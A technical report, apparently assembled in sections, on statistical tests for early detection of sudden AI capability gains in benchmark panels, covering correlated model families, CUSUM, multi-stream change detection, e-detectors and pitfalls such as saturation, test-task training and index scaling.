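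Assuming that the empirical null is normal is a further weakness. *Solving the Empirical Bayes Normal Means Problem with Correlated Noise* (2018) shows that correlation mainly adds moderately large z-values, not extreme ones. In its example, the fitted normal curve had a standard deviation of 1.6, but the z-values had much shorter tails than that curve. Such a null makes an extreme result look less surprising than it is, which reduces power when only one or two benchmarks shift. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) still describes dependence as a formidable challenge for large-scale testing, including for methods that estimate the null.

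### Related models

Efron traced part of the excess width in the breast cancer data to samples that resembled one another, which made the effective number of independent patients smaller than the actual number of patients. AI models have the same problem because developers release several versions of a model, train small models on the outputs of large ones (*distillation*), and fine-tune many models from a shared base.

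Suppose the 160 models form 40 families of four, and the models in each family have identical residuals. The panel then has only 40 independent rows, and the eigenvalue threshold rises from √(40/160) = 0.5 to √(40/40) = 1. A skill that raises scores on eight benchmarks by one standard deviation would exceed this threshold only once about 15% of the models had it, compared with 6.7% if all 160 models were independent.

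False alarms are an even greater danger. If residuals within each family are identical, the upper edge of the noise eigenvalues rises from 2.25 to 4, so an analyst who kept the critical value of 2.32 would nearly always raise an alarm, even when there is no new capability. Less extreme correlations also raise the edge, to 2.9 for a within-family correlation of 0.5 and to 3.6 for a correlation of 0.8.

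Even one family of related models can distort the analysis. If five of the 160 models were copies of one ordinary model and the rest were unrelated, the predicted largest eigenvalue would be about 2.5. That model's quirks, counted five times, would look like a factor that some models have and others lack.

The effective number of models depends on what the analyst estimates. If models come in families of four with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, 160 models are equivalent to 64 independent ones for estimating an average, but to 91 for estimating the covariance of two benchmarks, because the error in the covariance estimate depends on the square of the within-family correlation.

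### How alike are models?

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) compares item-by-item results for fine-tuned variants of several base models on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For variants with similar scores, the median correlation between results was 0.52 to 0.58 after training on example answers and 0.81 after training on preferences between answers. In one case where training changed the model little, the median was about 0.90.

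Models without a common base also resemble one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement would arise even between unrelated models, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

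The resemblance is greater among stronger models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for the fact that accurate models agree often by chance. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy, for example, are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Their measure is

(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement),

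computed from the probabilities that the models assign to each answer. Among 130 models, it rose with capability even though they compared only models from different developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. But forecasting errors are bound to be correlated to some degree. When an unlikely event happens, every reasonable forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

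Similarity that all models share does little harm to a capability test, because it lowers the benchmark's average score, which the analyst subtracts. The harm comes from extra similarity within families. In Kim and colleagues' regressions, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and having the same architecture raised it by 8. These effects are modest, but two Llama models on HELM, one apparently built from the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed. Removing near-copies may therefore solve much of the problem, although agreement on single questions is only indirect evidence about residuals across benchmarks.

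### Testing by family

The simplest remedy is to keep one model per family or average each family's residuals. To use all the models, an analyst can instead treat each residual as the sum of a family component and an individual component. *Computational Typology* (2025) does this for human languages, which resemble one another within families for much the same reason. Its statistical model with family components fitted the data far better than one that treated the languages as independent.

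Analysts can also resample whole families instead of single models. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) does this 10,000 times with 16 families of datasets, each time drawing 16 at random with replacement and refitting its statistical model. Its six families of algorithms are too few to resample reliably, so it leaves out one at a time instead. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) checks whether its five factors depend on any single developer by dropping each of 17 developers in turn, repeating the factor analysis, and measuring how closely the new loadings match the old ones.

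Resampling with replacement sets the threshold of an eigenvalue test too high, because it creates copies that inflate the largest eigenvalue. Shuffling each column separately sets the threshold too low, because it removes the similarity within model families. Random sign flips, which also handle unequal noise levels, work here if the analyst flips all of a family's residuals on a benchmark together. This preserves the similarity within families and removes the correlation between benchmarks, provided that the noise is symmetric and the families are independent.

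All these remedies require knowing which models are related. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) takes its most reliable cases from models on the Hugging Face platform whose descriptions name their base model. Developers of closed models often don't publish this information. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between a Google model and one from the company Writer, but found that the two models gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

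Model families also affect the noise level. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) predicted models' scores on many benchmarks from their scores on five. In most of its data sets, the predictions were worse for a family left out entirely than for single models left out at random. On MTEB, a suite for models that turn text into numerical vectors, the predictions explained between 32% and 87% of the variance, depending on which family was left out. Estimating the noise by leaving out one model at a time will therefore underestimate it for a new developer's first model, which has no relatives in the panel. The noise for such a model should be estimated by leaving out whole families.

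Leaving out a model family cannot show whether an alarm is real. If an alarm disappears when the analyst drops one developer's models, those models may share a quirk, or they may have a new capability that no other developer's models have yet. Early detection is mainly meant to catch the second case. More models from the same family would repeat either one, so the analyst needs evidence from new questions, different test software or another developer's models.

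## How soon can an alarm be raised as new models are released?

The tests described so far use a panel's scores from a single moment. An evaluator who monitors a panel repeats the test with every new model, and each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, applied separately to 20 ordinary releases, gives at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

The evaluator could raise the threshold from 1.64 to 2.33 standard deviations, which would lower the false alarm rate to 1%, or one per 100 releases on average. But testing each release separately does not count near misses. Three releases in a row at 2.0 standard deviations would not raise an alarm, although three ordinary releases would reach a total that high less than once in 3,000 times.

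To add up evidence over time, suppose each release yields one number X, the best weighted sum of its residuals. X has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for ordinary models. From some unknown release onwards, a new capability raises the mean to m, where m² is the signal strength δᵀΣ⁻¹δ from the previous section. This example assumes for now that releases are independent and that every release after the change has the capability. Its delays come from standard formulas, not from a study of benchmarks.

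### The CUSUM procedure

The best-known method for this problem is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page proposed in 1954 for industrial quality control. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, describe how it works. For each release, the analyst computes the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the result is with the new capability than without it. For normally distributed noise, this is

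Zₙ = mXₙ − m²/2.

The analyst adds it to a running total that starts at 0 and never falls below 0:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ).

The alarm goes off when W reaches a fixed threshold. Z averages −m²/2 for ordinary models, so W keeps returning to zero. After the change, Z averages +m²/2 and W climbs. Resetting W to zero whenever it would go negative has the same effect as testing every possible start date for the change and keeping the one with the most evidence.

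The table covers four releases for a signal strength of 3.0, or m = 1.73. A threshold of about 3.0 gives one false alarm per 100 releases on average.

| Release | X | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.98 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.41 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.96 | 3.47 |

CUSUM raises an alarm at the fourth release, although no single X reaches 2.33.

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. With a threshold that gives an average of 100 releases between false alarms, the waiting times still vary widely, and the chance of a false alarm within the first 20 releases is about 18%. If new capabilities appeared about once per 100 releases, roughly half of all alarms at that threshold would be false.

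### The shortest possible delay

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, found how short the delay can be. He measured it in the worst case, over all possible dates of the change and all possible results before it. If γ is the average number of releases before a false alarm, the smallest achievable worst-case delay is about

log γ / I,

where I is the information per release, the average of Z after the change. For a shift in normally distributed residuals, I is half of δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

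The formula follows from treating CUSUM as a series of tests, one starting at each release. If each test has at most a 1/γ chance of ever giving a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least γ. A threshold of log γ ensures this, and W climbs towards it by about I per release. Lorden also proved that no other method can do better as γ grows without limit. Fifteen years later, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for every γ, provided the threshold makes the average time to a false alarm exactly γ.

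In the previous section's example with correlated noise, a shift on four of 40 benchmarks had a strength of 3.0, and the same shift on all 40 had a strength of 0.35. At a rate of one false alarm per 100 releases, Lorden's formula gives a delay of about 3 releases (4.6/1.5) for the shift on four benchmarks and about 26 releases (4.6/0.175) for the shift on all 40.

The second figure is far too high because the formula is accurate only for very large γ. A standard approximation for CUSUM gives a delay of about 12 releases. The table compares the formula, CUSUM with a threshold set for the given γ, and a separate test at each release.

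| Average releases to a false alarm | Signal strength | Lorden's formula | CUSUM | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 26 | 12 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 39 | 24 | 161 |

CUSUM's advantage is small for a strong signal and frequent false alarms, but it grows quickly when the evaluator tolerates fewer of them.

The analyst has to choose m before knowing the size of the shift, but a wrong choice need not delay detection much. A CUSUM designed for a strength of 3.0 would detect the signal of 0.35 after about 16 releases instead of 12. Lorden also analysed a version that estimates the size of the shift from the data. Its delay follows the same formula when γ is very large.

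The delay in months depends on how many new models evaluators test each month. At an assumed two frontier releases a month, a delay of 2.7 releases is about six weeks and a delay of 12 is six months, while one false alarm per 100 releases means one about every four years. Testing several versions of the same model would shorten the delay much less than testing the same number of unrelated models, because the versions' residuals are correlated.

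The delay also grows if some later models lack the capability. If a random half of them have it and the signal strength is 3.0, Z averages zero. W then reaches the threshold only through chance runs of high scores, which takes about six releases instead of 2.7.

### When only some benchmarks change

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows which benchmarks to watch. In *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, Xie and Siegmund (2012) study the case where an unknown subset of many data streams changes at the same time. In a benchmark panel, each benchmark is a stream, and each model release adds one observation to every stream.

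Adding the log-likelihood ratios of all the benchmarks before running CUSUM can fail badly. If four of 40 benchmarks shift by one standard deviation, on average those four each add 0.5 per release but the other 36 each subtract 0.5, so the total falls by 16 per release.

Xie and Siegmund instead assume that each stream has a probability p₀ of being among those that change. For every possible start date, they add up each stream's observations since that date and divide by the square root of their number, which gives a standardised value U. They then compute

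Σ log(1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(U²/2))

over all the streams, with negative values of U set to zero. They raise an alarm if the result passes a threshold for any start date. A stream with a small U adds almost nothing, while one with a large U adds about U²/2 + log p₀. The method therefore suppresses most of the noise from unchanged streams.

*Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams* (Mei, 2010) presents a simpler method, which runs a separate CUSUM on each stream and adds up the results. It needs little computation and allows streams to change at different times. In the limit of very rare false alarms, its detection delay is the shortest achievable, whichever streams change.

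The methods differ considerably at realistic false alarm rates. *Optimal Sequential Detection in Multi-Stream Data* (Chan, 2015) modifies the mixture formula and compares the new version with the earlier methods. The table gives average delays in simulations with 100 independent streams, a shift of one standard deviation and one false alarm per 5,000 observations. Both mixture methods use p₀ = 0.1.

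| Streams that change | Largest single stream | Sum of CUSUMs | Mixture | Modified mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 23.0 | 14.2 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

If only one stream changes, an analyst who knew which stream it was would need about 14 observations to detect the change, so not knowing nearly doubles the delay. The modified mixture is the safest choice when the number of affected benchmarks is unknown, because it is the fastest or nearly the fastest in every row.

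The sum of CUSUMs should do best when benchmarks respond at different times, but its advantage is small. Chan also simulated 100 streams that changed one after another. With a shift of one standard deviation, the sum of CUSUMs took 11.9 observations to detect the change, and the modified mixture with a larger p₀ of 0.3 took 10.4. With half that shift, both took 20.7.

Chan's theory connects these delays to the detection boundary for rare and weak signals. If a benchmark shifts by μ at every release, its standardised total over k releases shifts by μ√k, so a weak signal grows until it crosses the boundary. In the earlier example, two of 40 benchmarks had to shift by 3.1 standard deviations for the largest-score test to detect them four times out of five. If they shift by only 1 standard deviation at each release, their standardised totals reach that level after about ten releases. This assumes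 a single test with a known start date, and searching over start dates adds to the delay.

Chan finds that, as the number of streams grows, the detection delay depends on how many of them change. If enough streams change, detection is possible at the first observation. If fewer change, the delay grows with the logarithm of the number of streams. If the number that change is smaller than log γ, where γ is the average number of observations between false alarms, the delay is roughly proportional to log γ divided by that number. For one false alarm per 100 releases, log γ is 4.6, so a capability that affects one to four benchmarks falls in this last range. Because these results are for large numbers of streams, they are only a rough guide for a panel of 40.

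Missing scores lengthen all these delays. In a panel that is one-fifth full, each benchmark has scores for about one release in five. If the noise is independent, the information per release falls to a fifth, so Lorden's formula gives a delay five times as long.

These methods also assume independent streams. If the noise covariance is known, *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015) recommends whitening the data and then setting p₀ to 1, because whitening can spread a shift on a few streams across all of them.

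### Checking at any time

Setting an exact CUSUM threshold requires knowing the full distribution of ordinary results. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) describes a method that requires much less. Its basic component is an *e-process*, a measure of evidence that starts at 1 and never becomes negative. If nothing has changed, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the analyst stops, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the analyst checks. A large value is therefore evidence of a change.

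An *e-detector* starts a new bet of 1 at each release and adds up the winnings:

Mₙ = Lₙ(Mₙ₋₁ + 1), with M₀ = 0.

L is the factor by which each bet grows or shrinks at a release. If nothing has changed, its expected value given all earlier results must be at most 1. Raising an alarm when M reaches 1/α keeps the average time to a false alarm at 1/α or longer. The results do not have to be independent or identically distributed.

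For the example with a strength of 3.0, L can be exp(Z). The four releases in the CUSUM table then give M = 0.4, 4.1, 7.7 and 62. Raising an alarm only when M reaches 100 ensures an average of at least 100 releases before a false alarm, so these four releases don't trigger an alarm. A fifth release with X = 1.2 would raise M to about 112 and trigger one. In this example, the e-detector needs one more release than CUSUM because it makes weaker assumptions.

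Shin and colleagues construct e-detectors for bounded data without assuming a particular distribution, so this method suits benchmark scores, which lie between 0% and 100%. They applied one to a basketball team's score differences, assuming only that no game's difference exceeded 80 points. The analyst must still specify the highest average that counts as ordinary, which was −1 point per game in their example.

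The method can also control the chance of ever raising a false alarm, instead of the average time to one. To do this, the analyst gives the bets starting stakes that add up to at most 1. Later bets then have to start very small, so later changes take longer to detect. Suppose the bet that starts at release j has a stake of 1/(j(j + 1)) and the evaluator allows a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If a change with a strength of 3.0 happens at release 100, the bet that starts there would need about eight releases to reach the threshold.

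### A change of slope

The delays above are for a change of *level*, where scores jump and stay higher. If the general factor starts to rise faster, the *slope* changes instead, so the shift is close to zero at first and grows with each release.

If the shift grows by c = 0.173 noise standard deviations per release, the tenth release after the change has a shift of 1.73, the same as every release in the level example. The information in release t is c²t²/2, which is 0.015 for the first release and 1.5 for the tenth. The first three releases contain less than 4% of the information in the first ten.

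The total information grows roughly with the cube of the number of releases, so the delay is a cube root. From the formula in Cao and colleagues, with an alarm threshold of log γ, it is roughly

(6 log γ / c²)^(1/3).

At a rate of one false alarm per 100 releases, the estimated detection delay is about 10 releases for a change in slope, compared with 3 for a change in level. Halving the slope makes the delay 59% longer, while halving the change in level makes Lorden's delay four times as long.

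Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of the best models rises by about 0.55 units a year on their scale. If that pace doubled and 24 models were released a year, the gap between the new trend and the old one would grow by 0.023 units with each release. If models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.1 units, the formula gives a delay of about eight releases, or four months. With a standard deviation of 0.2 units, it gives 13 releases, or more than six months. Testing twice as many models would shorten the delay in months by only about a fifth, because the two trends take time to separate.

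Ho and colleagues call their detection method ad hoc. It raises many false alarms, and they suggest that sequential testing might make it more reliable.

The simple CUSUM recursion does not work for a change of slope, because the expected shift at each release depends on when the change began. As new results arrive, the most likely start date can move backwards, according to *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021). The analyst therefore has to compare many possible start dates, usually within a window of recent releases. For each one, Cao and colleagues weight results in proportion to the time since the supposed start. The window must be longer than the expected detection delay, or it will cut off the early part of the rise.

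Subtracting each release's result from the next one's makes a change of slope harder to detect, even though it turns the change into a simpler change of level. The new level is only c, and subtracting two noisy results doubles the variance. At the tenth release, the difference carries 1/200 as much information as the original result. Cao and colleagues warn that subtraction can make a weak change undetectable, and in their aircraft engine data it almost erased a clear upward trend.

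## What changes when the panel and the trend move over time?

All the tests so far compare new scores with a baseline from earlier models. They assume *stationarity*, which means that once the analyst subtracts the usual trend, the residuals of ordinary models keep the same mean, spread and correlations. Benchmark panels rarely satisfy this assumption for long, because scores rise, evaluators replace benchmarks, and both the models and the test conditions change. The worked examples again apply standard formulas to made-up panels.

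Small baseline errors matter because pooling adds them up across benchmarks. Suppose the trend line underestimates ordinary progress by 0.02 noise standard deviations per release on each of 40 benchmarks. After 20 releases, the residuals average 0.4 instead of 0, and the sum test's Z averages 0.4 × √40, or 2.5. The test then gives a false alarm about four times in five. An overestimate of the same size would hide a real gain of 0.4 standard deviations on every benchmark.

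### Steady progress that looks like a burst

An S-shaped curve links capability to score. At a score of p, a small gain in capability raises the score by slope × p(1 − p) per unit of capability. With a slope of 1, that rate is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.09 at 10%, so the same small gain moves a benchmark at 50% by 2.8 times as much as one at 10%.

The table shows how this affects a straight-line baseline. Capability rises by 0.4 units every quarter, and the analyst fits the line to the first four quarters, when the score rises from 5% to 14%. Values in the last column are for 100 questions and include only the noise in the new score.

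| Quarter | Capability minus difficulty | Expected score | Straight-line forecast | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.4 | 19.8% | 16.8% | 3 | 0.7 |
| 6 | −1.0 | 26.9% | 19.9% | 7 | 1.6 |
| 7 | −0.6 | 35.4% | 23.1% | 12 | 2.6 |
| 8 | −0.2 | 45.0% | 26.2% | 19 | 3.8 |

By the seventh quarter, the score is far enough above the trend line to set off an alarm, even though the pace of progress never changed. Pooling benchmarks makes this problem worse if several of similar difficulty rise above their floor scores at the same time.

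Near the ceiling, the error reverses. A line fitted to four quarters in which the score rose from 35% to 65% forecasts 94% three quarters later, when ordinary progress would produce 86%. If the pace of progress had doubled right after the fit, the score would be 95%, which would look ordinary because it is close to the forecast. A linear baseline therefore produces false alarms while a benchmark's scores climb and hides real accelerations as the benchmark saturates.

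Differences in slope, or how quickly each benchmark's score rises with the ECI, add to the problem. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a rise in the ECI from 140 to 150 increases the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, but from 25% to 72% on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

An analyst can straighten the curve by converting each score to its *logit*, log(p/(1 − p)), which rises in proportion to capability if the S-shaped model is right. But this makes the noise larger at extreme scores. With 100 questions, the standard error of the logit is 0.20 at a score of 50%, 0.33 at 10% and 0.71 at 2%. The logit is infinite at 0% and 100%.

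### Factors that sort benchmarks by difficulty

Curvature also makes the eigenvalue tests misleading. Suppose a panel has three benchmarks with slopes of 1 and difficulties of −2, 0 and 2, and five models with capabilities of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Every score follows the curve exactly, without noise. The scores depend on only one ability, so a single factor should explain all the variation in them.

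Factor analysis looks for straight-line relationships, so it finds a second factor here. The easy and hard benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.92 with the medium one but only 0.74 with each other, and the eigenvalues are 2.72, 0.26 and 0.02. The second factor gives a positive weight to the easy benchmark, an equal negative weight to the hard one and no weight to the medium one. Its variance in the raw scores is 12 times the largest possible variance from counting noise on a 100-question benchmark, which is enough to distinguish it from noise in any of the panels considered earlier.

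Psychometricians have known about such *difficulty factors* for decades. In this example, the artefact is easy to recognise in a plot of the second factor against the first, because the points form an arch. The middle model, with 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one, has the highest value on the second factor, while the weakest and strongest models share the lowest. If developers released the five models in order of capability, the second factor would seem to appear and then fade.

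Restricting the panel to models of similar capability reduces the second factor's variance. If the five capabilities ran from −1 to 1 instead of −4 to 4, that variance would be about 57 times smaller. This is another reason to compute eigenvalues from recent models only.

Fitting curves instead of straight lines removes the artefact only if the curves have the right shape. One of the four axes in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* is "Legacy QA", a label for older question-answering tests. Such an axis could reflect an ability that developers no longer prioritise. Old benchmarks are also mostly easy, so a poor fit near their maximum scores could produce a similar axis.

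### Unrelated benchmarks that rise together

General progress, which inflates the correlations between related benchmarks, can also create a strong one between two unrelated benchmarks. Suppose each score rises by b noise standard deviations per release, and the noise in the two is independent. Over T releases, the trend adds a variance of

V = b²(T² − 1)/12

to each series, and their correlation is about V/(V + 1). With b = 0.2, this comes to 0.57 over 20 releases and 0.84 over 40. No common ability is needed, only two groups of developers improving two unrelated skills at the same time.

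If some of this trend remains in the residuals, it can look like a new factor in an eigenvalue test. If the analyst instead treats it as correlated noise, correcting for it will hide a real rise on all benchmarks, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.7.

### A panel in constant turnover

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. At two frontier releases a month, 24 to 72 models would come out in that time, and many would score too close to the floor or ceiling to provide much information. An analyst who wants 160 comparable models to estimate the correlations between benchmarks will rarely get them from frontier releases alone.

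The way designers choose questions can make scores rise even when ability doesn't. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each question in a large pool, and the designer keeps only those it failed on a single attempt. The model's recorded score on the new benchmark is 0%. On a second attempt, it will score about 10%, because it still has a 10% chance of solving each remaining question. Any later model of equal ability will also seem to have made progress.

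New benchmarks cause a related problem when they enter a capability index. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of their scores lie on the flat part of the curve. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1 and a true difficulty of 2 units, but the fit estimates its difficulty as 3. A model that scores 27% on it then appears to have a capability of 2 instead of 1. The first models to score above the floor may therefore appear to show a jump in capability.

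Dropping saturated benchmarks loses little information about the strongest models, but it removes the scores used to compare new models with old ones. A real change in the pace of progress then becomes harder to distinguish from a change in test difficulty. Changing the benchmarks in the panel can therefore cause false alarms and hide real changes.

A change in which models evaluators test can also look like a new capability. Suppose coding specialists score half a standard deviation higher than other models on four coding benchmarks, and their share of new releases rises from 20% to 60%. The average residual on these benchmarks rises by 0.2 standard deviations. Over 20 releases with independent noise, that is 1.8 standard errors, even though no model can do anything new. A growing share of small, cheap models would lower the average and could cancel out a real gain at the frontier.

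Test conditions change as well. Many scores on SWE-bench Verified jumped when Epoch AI upgraded its evaluation method, according to gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Ho and colleagues warn that scores from outside sources generally come from different *scaffolds*, the software that prompts a model and gives it tools. More tools or a larger reasoning budget can raise many scores at once and cause a false alarm. An outdated scaffold can hide a real ability and delay the alarm until someone replaces the scaffold.

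### Training on the test task

Developers can also prepare models for the kind of task in benchmarks without using the test questions. In *Training on the Test Task*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) consider this legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but show that it distorts comparisons between older and newer models.

They tested 56 base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants, on the knowledge test MMLU and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. To separate a model's date from its size, they fitted

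score = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where C is the computation used in training, c is the point at which scores leave the chance level r, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest. The coefficient θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then trained every model on the same extra data, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and tested it again. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant.

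Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, giving only some of the older models the extra training recreated a gap like the original one, and giving it to all of them removed the gap again. In the second, the researchers changed the question format. Newer models had no significant advantage on ARC Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (common sense) when the test measured which answer a model rated as the most probable continuation, but they were well ahead when the prompt listed the options as in MMLU. Putting MMLU into the continuation format removed their lead there too, so the newer models were better at multiple-choice tests but did not necessarily know more.

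In a panel, such training can look exactly like a new capability. Suppose half the models gain 7 points on each of ten multiple-choice benchmarks, where the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points. The spike strength is 0.25 × 10 × 1.4², or 4.9, well above the threshold of 0.5 in the earlier panel of 160 models and 40 benchmarks. The alarm would reflect a real difference between the models, but that difference would have little to do with the subjects of the tests.

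Training on the task also changes how much compute models need before their scores rise above chance. The older models began to score above chance on MMLU at around 10²² training operations. After extra training on 64,000 examples, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a seventeenth as much. Some models that scored at chance therefore had ability that a little extra training could bring out.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends giving every model the same extra training as a default part of benchmarking. This would be hard to apply to a frontier panel, because evaluators would need permission to train each model and enough suitable data for each task. If a developer has taught one model a useful new skill, giving the other models the same training could also remove the difference that an early-warning test is meant to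 detect.

### Acceleration depends on the scale

Even with a stable panel, whether progress has sped up depends on how the scale converts scores into capability. In his August 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that no existing measure is known to be an *interval scale*, on which a unit represents the same amount at every point, as a degree Celsius does.

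Lewis distinguishes two steps, one from a test result to the quantity being measured and another from that quantity to what people care about. Ranking requires only a loose connection at each step, since a student with more correct answers is probably better at mathematics. Claims about the size of a difference require nearly exact connections. Getting six answers out of ten right instead of four does not make a student 50% better at mathematics.

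The distances between values on an index such as the ECI come from the curve assumed to relate capability to benchmark score. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve makes a rise from 5% to 10% worth 0.75 units of capability and a rise from 45% to 50% worth 0.20. On a curve that is straight between 0% and 100%, the two rises are equal. The data hardly favour either curve. Lewis notes that when Ho and colleagues tried both, the logistic curve explained about 86% of the variation and the straight one about 87%.

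The index also assumes that the benchmarks' curves differ only in position and slope. Lewis argues that without this assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

A comparison with METR's measure of task length, the time horizon, shows how much the choice can matter. Ho and colleagues found that

time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

fits the two measures well, with an R² of 0.85. A steady rise of 0.55 capability units a year then corresponds to time horizons that grow 7.6-fold every year. The same progress is a straight line on one scale and an explosion on the other. Lewis gives a striking case: Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. If capability is proportional to minutes, that single update was a larger advance than everything before it.

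Adding new benchmarks can also change the scale over time. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones in the ECI, and suspects that tests of reasoning entered the panel just as developers began to release reasoning models. METR's set of tasks has a similar shift, from short coding steps to longer projects. The apparent acceleration in 2024 on both measures could therefore be partly a shared artefact. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because steeper slopes are also compatible with a real acceleration that the index measures correctly.

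Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that equal jumps in the ECI should in theory be equally "impressive" at any level, although other things people care about need not rise in proportion. This describes how the scale is meant to work and does little to answer Lewis's objection. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers better support for the scale by finding a speed-up on several measures. This evidence is stronger the more those measures differ in their tasks and scoring.

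A better reply is that early detection often doesn't need an interval scale. Converting a steady trend to another smooth scale can bend it gradually but can't put a sudden break in it. A sharp change of slope therefore requires either a real change or a break in how capability was measured, and an analyst can check for the second. Lewis also concedes that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture, since the ECI and a simple ranking of the models have a correlation of about 0.97. That correlation is more reassuring for long-term trends than for a test meant to detect a small change in slope within months.

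Tests for a gain on a few benchmarks depend less on the scale if some earlier models had the same general ability as the new one, because the analyst can compare their scores with the new model's directly. If the new model surpasses all earlier ones, the analyst has no such comparison group and must extrapolate the assumed curves to get the expected scores.

### The value of a perfect score

The strongest models get perfect scores on some benchmarks, which creates a further difficulty. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a version of the index that estimates a range of plausible capabilities for each model. This version describes scores with a beta distribution, which excludes exactly 0 and 1, so Epoch AI first clips all scores to between 0.001 and 0.999. In November, Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100%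 scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results.

On the logit scale, 0.999 is 6.9 and 0.99 is 4.6. This difference corresponds to 11 ECI points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21 per ECI point, and to 29 on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. The index combines many scores, so the effect on a model's final value will usually be smaller.

The clipped value also changes how surprising a perfect score appears. For a benchmark with a noise parameter of 0.1 and a model with an expected score of 0.9, a recorded score of 0.999 is about 21 times less probable than one of 0.99 under Epoch AI's formula. A perfect score clipped to 0.999 therefore pushes the model's estimated capability upwards much harder than one clipped to 0.99.

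The benchmark usually cannot justify such precision. A perfect result on 100 questions is compatible with a true success rate of 97%, and a score of zero is compatible with one of 3%. An index could use the number of correct answers directly, since the probability of a perfect result is p¹⁰⁰, where p is the true success rate, and this is finite for every p. The index would still need to allow for noise from sources other than the choice of questions.

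Clipping matters most for the models that an early-warning system monitors. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. A model with an ECI of 174 has an expected score of 99.8% on ARC-AGI, using the slope and difficulty given above. Before treating such a score as a change in pace, an analyst should check whether it stays above the trend with a different clipping limit or without the perfect scores.

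### Remedies and their limits

*Differencing*, or subtracting each release's result from the next one's, removes a steady trend and the false correlation between unrelated rising benchmarks. But it also weakens the evidence for a lasting jump or a change of slope. A capability that raises all later releases by 1.73 standard deviations appears in only one difference, where the extra noise reduces it to 1.22, and CUSUM has nothing more to add up after that. Differencing also doesn't remove curvature, because the changes between releases grow as a benchmark approaches 50%.

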